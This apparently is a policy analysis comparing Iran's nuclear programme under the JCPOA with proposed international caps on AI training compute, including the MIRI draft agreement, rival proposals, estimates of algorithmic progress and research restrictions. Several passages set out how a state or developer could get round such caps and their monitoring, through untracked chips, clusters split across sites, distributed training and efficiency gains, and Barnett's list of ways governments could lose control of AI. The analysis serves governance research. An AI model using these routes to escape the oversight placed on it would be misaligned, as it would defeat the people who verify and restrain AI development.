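| Uranium enriched, in gas form | at most about 200 kg of uranium (300 kg of gas) | about 9,040 kg of uranium |
| Breakout time for uranium | roughly a year | a week or less |
| Arak reactor | old vessel filled with concrete | new reactor unfinished, no fuel loaded |
| Spent fuel from Arak | none | none |
| Known reprocessing plant | none | none |

The stock included 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. Albright and colleagues count 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium per weapon, or about 22.5 kg of uranium-235. Iran had no plutonium from Arak, but if it had enriched the 60 percent uranium further, it would have had enough for around ten weapons, allowing for some losses.

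### Why Iran rebuilt enrichment and left plutonium alone

The concrete in the calandria looks like an obvious explanation for why the uranium and plutonium routes came back so differently. Iran could reinstall a stored centrifuge, but it could not reuse the old reactor vessel.

The centrifuge numbers don't support this explanation very well. In November 2024 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed, by Albright and colleagues' count. Nearly 11,700 were advanced models, which leaves about 7,300 first-generation machines. The deal had let Iran keep about 6,100 of these in place at Natanz and Fordow, so the store can account for a net gain of only about 1,200. The store also held about 1,000 advanced machines, so it can explain at most about 2,200 of the nearly 13,000 centrifuges Iran had added, or roughly one in six. Iran may have used other stored machines as spares, but it must have built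 most of the new capacity after the deal began.

Destroying the stored centrifuges would therefore have slowed Iran down without stopping it, because its engineers still knew how to make better ones. Iran also had people who knew how to build a reactor, and restoring the old core was estimated to take around two years. Seven years passed between the American withdrawal and the strikes. The concrete in the core can explain about two years of delay at Arak, but Iran evidently chose not to use the other five to restore the reactor.

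One reason for Iran's lack of interest in the plutonium route was that it had no reprocessing plant. Even if it had finished a reactor of the old design, it would have had no known way to extract a weapon's worth of plutonium from the spent fuel. Building a reprocessing plant would have taken longer than adding another hall of centrifuges. It would also have been a much clearer sign to other governments that Iran wanted a weapon, since Iran had no power reactors that needed recycled plutonium as fuel. But the deal's ban on reprocessing stopped restraining Iran in 2021, when it dropped its commitments, and there is still no public evidence that it started building a plant. This lack of a plant was therefore also partly a result of Iran's lack of interest.

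Iran's engineers also seem to have preferred the new reactor, as Kamalvandi said in remarks Hickey quoted in 2021. The name IR-20 and the plan to start the reactor in 2026 fit his account. That preference explains why Iran did not go back to the old design, but not why the better reactor was still unfinished nine years after the deal took effect. The trouble with waivers may explain part of the delay. The slow pace also suggests that Arak was a low priority, and an official who doesn't want to spend money on the old reactor has good reason to praise the new one.

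Enrichment was a much better bargaining tool. Albright and colleagues estimated that in late 2024 Iran would have needed about five and a half months to make its first weapon's worth of uranium from natural uranium, one and a half months from uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, and a week or less if it started partly from its 60 percent stock. Each addition to the more enriched stocks shortened the time, and the IAEA reported the amounts every quarter. Iran could also offer to slow down. In November 2024 it began preparing to stop the growth of its 60 percent stock at the request of the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi. Iran gave up little by offering this because, as Albright and colleagues objected, it could easily reverse the step.

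A new plutonium programme would not have let Iran increase pressure gradually in this way. Iran would have had to build a core, run it for months and then separate the plutonium, and for most of that time it would have been no closer to a usable weapon. Hickey similarly concluded in 2021 that enrichment gave Iran a flexibility that plutonium did not.

Yet an unfinished reactor can also give a government leverage. According to Hickey, a dispute over freezing construction at Arak held up the interim accord of 2013. At the time, though, the old vessel was in place and Iran was talking about starting the reactor within months. After 2016 Iran was years away from being able to make that threat again. The concrete probably mattered most because it made threatening a return, which was still possible, useless while Iran was looking for quick ways to press Washington.

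Vulnerability to attack may also have mattered. Iran had built Fordow inside a mountain and stored highly enriched uranium in tunnels at Isfahan. A research reactor with its cooling system is harder to bury or move, and Arak's location was well known. The difference was only one of degree, though, because the 2025 strikes severely damaged the enrichment plants too.

These explanations all predict the same outcome, and the case of Iran cannot show how much each one mattered, mainly because the plutonium route was never complete. When the United States withdrew in 2018, Iran had thousands of centrifuges running and a trained workforce to operate them, but no finished reactor at Arak, no spent fuel from one and no known reprocessing plant. Expanding enrichment would have been quicker even without the concrete. A fair test of how much the concrete mattered would need a country that had both routes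 working, permanently disabled its reactor, stored its centrifuges, and later wanted a weapon option back.

Events did not test all four measures. Because the rebuilt reactor never ran, Iran never had to send the reactor's spent fuel abroad, and nobody found out whether another country would have accepted it. Iran kept to the reprocessing ban, but it had nothing from Arak to reprocess. The redesign faced the hardest test, because Iran's parliament ordered the government to reverse it and the government did not.

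The evidence that Iran did not pursue plutonium is also stronger for some steps than for others. Inspectors were inside the reactor building a month before the first strikes, so it was almost certainly unfinished and empty. They had been unable to monitor heavy-water production or the making of shielded cells since February 2021, and after June 2025 they could not enter the laboratories where small-scale separation work might take place.

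## Ways around a cap on AI training compute

An agreement on AI needs something that inspectors can count, as the IAEA counted centrifuges in Iran. To train a model, developers need data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy and hide. Computing power requires chips, which fill buildings, draw electricity and come from very few factories. Proposals for international agreements therefore usually start with computing power.

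Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use for AI. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90 percent of the advanced processors inside them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and three firms make the special memory these chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of how states could enforce AI agreements, concludes that governments could track new chips from the factory onwards. At worst, they could halt production at a handful of plants.

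Chips that firms have already sold are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of frontier AI chips made so far at 20.2 million, of which the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to an owner. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The IAEA had similar trouble tracking Iran's heavy water after losing its cameras.

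Many researchers would rather limit models' abilities than their training compute, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which plans a "pause button" for large training runs, adds that tests of a finished model can miss dangers nobody thought to test for. A developer can estimate a run's compute in advance, so a compute limit can apply before the model exists.

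### The MIRI draft

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until developers can do it safely. Under their draft, the United States and China would govern the agreement together, each with a veto, and a technical body would coordinate inspections.

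The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must open its code and data to inspectors, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone can train without permission. The draft also bans post-training, the further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of them are public.

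Countries would also have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and move it to a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. The draft restricts some research so that better methods do not undermine the limits.

Scher and colleagues chose the cluster limit to fit the training limits. They estimate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so the owner of one small unregistered cluster could hardly break the main ban. At the same rate, the cluster would reach the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks. The cluster limit therefore protects much less against forbidden post-training than against training from scratch.

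Under the draft, registered chips could keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues admit that this shortens the breakout time. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed to develop superintelligence. The JCPOA's parties made a similar choice when they let Iran store its surplus centrifuges instead of destroying them.

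Iran later built most of its new centrifuges itself, but few countries could do the same with AI chips. A state that left an AI agreement would depend much more on the chips it already had, so leaving them intact would be riskier. The draft lets the two governments limit yearly chip production to contain this risk. The JCPOA had no such limit on heavy-water production.

### How other proposals compare

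Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits: the MIRI draft, the "pause button" plan, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025), and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Some proposals also limit a cluster's speed, in FLOP per second. The chip numbers in the table are based on an H100's speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
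|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training banned above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Licence or monitoring above | 10²² FLOP | none | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Post-training | banned above 10²³ FLOP | no limit | licence for changes that add capability | no limit |
| Largest cluster free of control | 16 H100s | no limit | about 100 H100s | about 1,000 H100s |
| Clusters banned above | no limit | no limit | about 10,000 H100s | about 100,000 H100s |

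A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would permit a training run about 300 times larger than DeepSeek-V3's, so it would mainly restrain future models. The MIRI draft's cap is a thousand times lower, at 10²⁴ FLOP, and would forbid companies from repeating runs they have already completed, such as DeepSeek-V3's.

The cluster limits also differ in how much they would hinder a secret project. To reach 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, a developer would need about 32,000 H100s running at full theoretical speed. Splitting them into clusters just small enough to escape control would require about 2,000 sites under the MIRI draft, about 320 under Miotti and colleagues' plan and 32 under Aguirre's. Real projects run less efficiently and would need more chips and sites, but the ratios between the plans would stay the same.

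The other four proposals are studies of verification by Wasil and colleagues, Harack and colleagues, Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart, whose study is *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). These four do not specify the size of the cap. The next table shows how all eight proposals deal with better algorithms, training spread over many sites, and existing models.

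| | Better algorithms | Distributed training | Existing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | research restrictions, a list of approved methods, adjustable limits | low cluster limit, research restrictions | cap on post-training |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | experts regularly revise the limit | limits on links between chips | hardware that restricts which models run |
| Miotti and colleagues | open | cluster limits only | licence for changes that add capability |
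| Aguirre | open | limits on links between chips, cluster limits | open |
| Scher and Thiergart | a "core difficulty" with no full answer | limits on links between chips | may need rules later |
| Harack and colleagues | open | limits on links between chips | open |
| Wasil and colleagues; Baker and colleagues | open | open | open |

For the proposals by Miotti, Aguirre, Wasil, Harack and Baker, "open" means that Koopmanschap and Barten list no specific measure. The survey covers hardware controls and leaves research bans for later work, so it may miss rules on algorithms in these proposals. Even so, the proposals do more to limit distributed training, which needs chips and cables, than to limit better algorithms, which need neither once discovered.

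### Barnett's fifteen ways to lose control

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI and judges how far each could be undone. He helped write the MIRI draft and uses it as his model, so his list is not an independent test of the draft.

| | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
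| Hardware | | existing chips that nobody can track; new production that nobody can track | owners defeat the monitoring |
| Training limits | better algorithms; new kinds of AI and more computing when models run | distributed training; failed research restrictions | |
| Dangerous models | development; release; release of models that can run autonomously | | |
| Politics | | society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change | company influence; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |

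These are only judgements, but they fit what happened in Iran. A state that refuses inspectors can let them back in, as Iran did at Bushehr in 2026. Governments can in principle collect chips that have spread too widely, though at great cost. They cannot make researchers forget a method, just as no agreement could make Iran's engineers forget how to build centrifuges.

Barnett also traces which developments cause or worsen others. Eight of these developments can lead directly to a catastrophically dangerous model, which he defines broadly to include models that could speed up AI research enough to produce a dangerous successor. Training such a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but someone with a copy could run it on a few. Governments would then have to control inference, the running of finished models, which Barnett considers much harder than controlling training.

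Barnett sees no reliable way to tell when governments are about to lose control. In Iran, inspectors could compare the plutonium in a fuel pool with the IAEA's figure of 8 kg. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for AI, so he recommends acting early. That reduces the chance of acting too late, but governments would bear the burden of restrictions before they knew they needed them.

### Alternatives and multipliers

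Either uranium or plutonium was enough for a bomb, and progress with one did not help with the other. Finishing the original Arak reactor would have bypassed the uranium limits without weakening them.

Better algorithms and distributed training affect a compute cap differently. A model's capability depends roughly on the compute that goes into it, multiplied by how efficiently the training methods use that compute. Researchers call this product effective compute:

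effective compute = physical compute × efficiency of the methods

Suppose a cap limits training to 10²⁴ FLOP. If methods become ten times more efficient, a run within the cap can do what once took 10²⁵ FLOP. If a developer instead uses ten times the permitted compute by secretly spreading a run over many sites, it gets the same result without better methods. If it does both, its effective compute is 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times what negotiators meant to allow.

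Better methods also make secret training easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find undisguised data centres down to about 10,000 H100s, which draw 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. A tenfold gain in efficiency would cut a 10,000-chip project to 1,000 chips, and a site of that size looks much like an ordinary commercial building. In Barnett's classification, too, distributed training and better algorithms worsen each other's effects.

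Because both routes need chips, reducing the number of untracked chips also limits what better methods can achieve in secret. If inspectors find nine tenths of the hidden chips, the rest can do only a tenth as much, whatever the algorithm. The uranium limits did not restrict the plutonium route at Arak in this way.

Iran's plutonium and uranium routes were also somewhat connected, because using more highly enriched fuel at Arak would have given Iran a reason to enrich further. Negotiators could avoid this by choosing another fuel. Negotiators of a cap on AI training compute have no similar option, because the results of any kind of training depend on both compute and methods.

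Two things would come closer to being a separate route around a cap. Scher and colleagues warn that a new approach to AI might need far less compute than current methods, and that their proposed agreement might not work if so. Nobody has shown that such an approach exists, whereas reactors had been making plutonium for decades before the JCPOA. Existing models are a more immediate problem, because their owners have already used the compute needed to train them. A developer can build on one of these models with a much smaller training run, and a cap on training does not stop people from running a model that is already dangerous.

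### Arguments against a cap

If governments wanted only a short pause, a cap might be enough without restricting research or tracking down small clusters. Scher and colleagues discuss one reason to think so: AI systems might soon do much of the research needed to make more powerful systems safe. They consider this too uncertain to rely on, though they accept that even five years could reduce the risk substantially.

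How long a cap would work depends on where it is set and how fast methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, training runs at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could match what 10²⁷ FLOP can do today after a little over six years. At the fastest rate, they could do so in less than two. Barnett thinks governments would probably need research restrictions to hold back progress for more than a few months. That estimate is plausible for a cap near the current frontier, where any improvement in methods produces a model more capable than any before it. A lower cap would work for longer, but not for the decades MIRI has in mind unless progress in methods almost stopped.

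Compute is also a poor proxy for danger. Scher and Thiergart say the size of a training run is only "sometimes" a guide to risk. A system for self-driving cars might use a lot of compute without threatening anyone, which is why the MIRI draft allows exceptions for such work. A smaller general model might be more dangerous, especially if it becomes more capable when given more time to work on a problem.

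Nuclear limits were also proxies, but the physics behind them was stable. A reactor of a given power with a given fuel makes about as much plutonium in 2035 as in 2015, whereas each year's methods change what 10²⁴ FLOP can produce. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold whenever tests show that developers have reached a given level of performance with less compute. That would correct the proxy only after someone had trained such a model. The MIRI draft lets the technical body's director change thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the change needs American and Chinese approval, so either government could keep an outdated limit in place.

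The objection is a good reason to revise the threshold and allow exceptions, but it doesn't provide a better trigger. Capability tests come after at least some training, and Barnett points out that nobody can prove to a rival that they have deleted every copy of a model. If governments waited for a test to reveal danger, they might miss the easiest time to prevent it.

The broadest objection is that governments should not cap AI at all. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up useful technology, cost industry money, surrender the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It would also give governments powers to monitor data centres and researchers, which an authoritarian government could abuse. They answer that a race to superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. That answer will persuade few people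 who doubt that superintelligence is near, because they would be accepting certain surveillance to prevent a danger they consider speculative.

The disagreement is mostly about the size of the risk. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperformed people at every task. Most respondents therefore gave a lower figure. A government that shared their view might still want some restrictions, but it would have less reason to accept a halt lasting decades.

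President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and calls the technology "almost completely good", though he also says it needs careful watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is his administration's term for AI.) Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants lawmakers to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

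### What governments have agreed so far

None of the main agreements the American government had reached by late November 2026 caps training compute. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models, check those controls internally, bring in an outside auditor and have a board committee review the findings. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the one-page document is voluntary, carries no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. The accord also doesn't specify what the auditors must test.

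A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore due by early February 2027.

The United States and China also agreed in September to hold regular talks about AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which provide for discussing risks and benefits and for a channel to report incidents. Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks should also help the two countries share ways of testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

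After the meeting on 19 November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions involving AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that China's state news agency described Xi's position more generally, as keeping AI under human control. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, so neither government has published a text that the other could hold it to.

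The talks could still help prepare for a stronger agreement. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and trust-building measures, and Barnett wants the two countries to exchange information about their large data centres. An incident channel would give officials some practice sharing sensitive information, but it would not let either side count the other's chips.

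The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, although it has allowed some under licence, such as Nvidia's H200, according to VOA. These controls limit what Chinese developers can buy, but they do not cap the size of training runs in either country.

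## Better algorithms under a fixed cap

Under a cap, effective compute can still grow, because each operation achieves more as researchers find better ways to train models. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, a run of C operations in t years' time is worth as much as a larger run today:

effective compute after t years = C × gᵗ

The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP using 2025 methods has 500 times the compute of a run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The smaller run can match it once methods are 500 times more efficient. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, that takes log 500 ÷ log g years, which is about 5.7 years at 3 times a year, 3.5 years at 6 times, and 1.5 years at 60 times. All three rates come from published estimates.

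*From AGI to ASI* (2026) attributes the growth of effective compute to cheaper hardware (1.5 times a year), higher spending (2.5 times) and better algorithms (about 3 times), which multiply to roughly 11 times a year. A cap stops cheaper hardware and higher spending from enlarging any single run. Better algorithms account for about 45 percent of the growth on a logarithmic scale, so effective compute would still grow nearly half as fast as before.

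By the draft's figures, a cluster of 16 H100s, which needs no registration, would use half the compute the cap allows in a year. If methods improve threefold each year, such a cluster could match the 2025 run less than eight months after the capped run does, with no inspector present.

### How researchers estimate the rate

Researchers have to infer the efficiency of training methods indirectly. They collect models whose training compute, release date and performance they know, then estimate how much of the improvement over time compute does not explain.

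Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, began with a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the amount of training data, and E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. The other letters are constants. The researchers multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the year, then fitted the growth rates to the historical record. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that they used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, which most later work rounds to 3.

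Other methods give similar figures. The compute needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition halved about every nine months. Adjusted for cheaper hardware, the price of reaching a fixed score on several tests fell about threefold each year. But *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that estimates like these measure different things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

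The 2024 study also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time. One of its authors has since called this clearly false in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 Epoch AI newsletter. He accepts that correcting the assumption could change the result a great deal, and cites a critic who argued that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of loss. They put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, so that they could compare an old model with a new one even if the two had never taken the same test. To separate the effect of compute from the effect of methods, they turned to three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Meta trained every model within a family by the same recipe, so differences in capability should come from compute alone:

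capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. On average k was 0.168, and among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The full range is 1 to 50, mainly because k was estimated from three families of four models each. The LLaMA 3.1 family alone gives a factor of 20 a year, while the two older families give 4 and 5.

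This study also shows how much a fixed cap might slow progress. With compute held constant, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the leading models when compute is growing. The gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is about 0.55 units, so on the central estimate an advance of that size would take nearly two years under a cap instead of one.

The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models released between 2023 and 2025. For each level of capability, the author drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The median slope was 16-fold a year, and an average using weights the author chose by judgement was about 60-fold. The author's forecast for the following year is lower than the figure in the title, at 20-fold with an 80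 percent interval of 2 to 200.

Part of the difference comes from what each study counts. Catch-up progress is the decline in the training compute needed to reach a capability that others have already reached. Latecomers can copy published methods and train on the outputs of a larger model (distillation). Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models. MIRI's estimate also includes post-training, which has lately produced "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. These models use more compute when people run them, which offsets some of the compute saved in training.

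The data are also sparse. Developers often don't disclose their training compute, and a trend line fitted to a handful of models can have almost any slope. Epoch AI mentions one such estimate of 30,000-fold progress a year. Developers also tune their models to well-known tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range | Years to gain a factor of 500 |
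|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× | 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | leading models, without distillation | 6× | 1–50× | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI | best guess, with post-training | 10× | 2–50× | 2.7 |
| MIRI, median | catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× | | 2.2 |
| MIRI, weighted average | catch-up, 2023–2025 | 60× | | 1.5 |

For the first years of a cap, catch-up progress is the more relevant measure. Existing models exceed what the MIRI draft would let anyone train, so capped developers would be catching up with them. Once they caught up, they would have no larger model to imitate, and progress would probably slow. Even so, a plan that assumes training efficiency will less than double each year is hard to defend. In a simple comparison, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better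 on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

These estimates assume that a better method helps small and large runs equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tested that assumption. The 2024 study implied that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The MIT team trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Adding published estimates for innovations they hadn't tested brought the total gain to about 76-fold.

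They then compared the LSTM, the standard design before 2017, with the Transformer, which underlies today's language models, at increasing sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8 times to 29 times within the range they tested. When they extended the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, the total gain from all innovations came to 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from the switch to the Transformer and a later correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data.

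If most progress is of this kind, a cap would slow it in two ways. Developers could not use methods that help only in larger runs, and they might never find them, because such methods show little benefit in small experiments. The correction just mentioned is an example, since an influential 2020 study got the balance between model size and data wrong partly because its models were too small. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

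That is good news for a cap, but "small" in these experiments means around 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ FLOP. The limit in the MIRI draft is a hundred million times the larger figure. The draft leaves runs of up to 10²² FLOP unmonitored, and even those can be almost as large as the runs for which the team calculated the 3,360-fold gain. Developers under the cap would therefore keep nearly all the gains already found. They might miss out on the next set, but the evidence for that is an extrapolation across several orders of magnitude from models with fewer than 30 million parameters.

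*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It also finds that compute drives progress among the leading models. In its data, training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold while shared algorithmic improvements raised efficiency by 7.5 times. But it finds the largest effects of technical progress below the frontier, where a cap would confine everyone.

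A cap might also lead researchers to look for methods that suit small training runs, since their runs could no longer grow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that the field may have produced methods suited to large runs because its runs kept getting larger. If so, the slow progress at small scale before 2023 is a poor guide to progress under a cap, because hardly anyone with a large budget was trying to improve small runs.

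### Would a cap slow the research itself?

Researchers need compute for experiments too, so a cap could hold back the discovery of better methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. For each one, he added up the compute for all the experiments in the paper that introduced it and recorded the speed of the hardware.

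The compute figures are low. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, and each model fitted on one machine with eight chips. Under the draft's assumptions, a cluster of 16 H100s could do that much arithmetic in about 40 minutes. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training compute, because they made existing calculations faster without changing the result. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. The experiments for ZeRO, which spreads a large model's memory across many chips, used equipment as fast as about 50 H100s.

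Barnett then estimated how many of the 36 could have been developed under a cap. He considered limiting each project to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or to eight H100s. In either case, about half would still have been possible. He concludes that compute caps alone "are unlikely to dramatically slow AI algorithmic progress". The MIRI draft would be less restrictive than either limit because it leaves clusters of 16 H100s unrestricted and caps each training run, whereas Barnett's limits apply to the whole project.

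His method can err in both directions. It undercounts the compute that the research used, because papers rarely report failed experiments and other teams often confirm a method at larger scale afterwards. But the researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to economise. Under a cap, they would stop unpromising experiments sooner and choose questions that took less compute to answer. The catalogue also leaves out post-training and anything that companies have kept secret.

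If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a few innovations account for nearly all the gain, so half the innovations need not mean half the progress. The most valuable one, the Transformer, took little compute to discover. A cap in 2017 would not have prevented it, though people might have taken longer to notice how well it scaled.

Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the median innovation will need about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s by 2028. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow research. The MIRI draft's limits on runs and clusters are no higher, so the draft could hamper research more in 2028 than it would have in 2020. This assumes the trend reflects what research requires, but it may reflect only how much compute laboratories could afford.

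### Lowering the cap

If methods keep improving, governments could keep effective compute constant by dividing the cap by g each year. If g is 3, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to 10²² in a little over four years. If g is 10, it would take two years. After that, the cap would forbid runs that the draft now allows without permission.

The limit on unregistered clusters would have to fall too. If it fell by a factor of three each year, it would drop from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues say that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt that governments could monitor all of these computers and think it would be wrong to try.

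Setting a falling cap also requires a good estimate of how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates run from about 3 to 60 times a year. If governments cut the cap to a third each year while methods became ten times as efficient, the effective limit would rise about elevenfold in two years. The agreement itself would help improve the estimate, because under the MIRI draft inspectors would see the code, data and compute of every monitored run, information that outside researchers lack today.

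Inspectors could also look for sudden jumps in the pace of progress. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a statistical test usually detected a doubling of that pace within two or three months. It also raised false alarms in 38 percent of the simulations in which the pace had not changed, so a technical body could use it to start an inquiry but could hardly use it to cut the cap automatically. The test works only on models that somebody has tested, so it would miss a secret programme.

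Lowering the cap therefore gains a few years. MIRI's "decades" might mean a thirty-year halt. To keep a capped run from catching up with the example's 2025 run in that time, methods could improve by no more than about 23 percent a year. All estimates of recent progress are much higher, which is why the draft also restricts research.

### Restricting the research

Article VIII of the MIRI draft covers four kinds of work:

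- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capability or sharply reduce the compute needed
- methods for training outside monitored facilities or evading the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international office, the Research Controls division, would sort this work into prohibited and controlled research. Governments would have to stop prohibited research, but controlled research could continue if they monitored it and let the office review it. The office could move the boundary between the two as the field changed, and it could add approaches to AI other than today's machine learning.

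Research on particular applications would remain legal, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. The test is whether the work advances general abilities. This test is easy to apply to a program that reads X-rays, but harder to apply to one that designs chemistry experiments, because a system that does this well might need many of the same abilities as a general model.

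Data would cause similar trouble. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in model design between GPT-2 and OLMo-2, a more recent open model, with improvements in training data over about the same period. On what they call a naive reading, most of the progress in pretraining from 2019 to 2024 came from collecting and filtering data better. The draft's wording is broad enough to cover that work, but search engines and many other businesses also filter web pages routinely. A ban aimed at new model designs could miss the larger source of progress, and a ban that included data work would reach well beyond AI laboratories.

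Governments would also have to stop people from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries start by restricting funding and publication, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

Limits on publication would probably slow the spread of new methods more than their discovery. Every innovation in Barnett's catalogue came from a paper that other developers could read. Companies already keep some methods to themselves, and *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that the compute developers need for the same capability varies by a factor of up to 61. Wider secrecy would make it harder for a small group to catch up, but other governments would lose an easy way to see how fast the field was moving.

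To let countries check on each other, Article IX would have each one create or empower an agency to keep in touch with researchers in fields close to the restricted research, tell them what is restricted, punish violations, and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, possibly with someone from the researcher's own government present. They would also track where those people worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories.

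The number of people involved makes an interview programme more plausible than it sounds. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Interviewing all 5,000 twice a year would take about 40 interviews per working day, which two large governments could manage. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and interviewing them as often would take 560 a day. Tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI, too many for any interview programme to reach.

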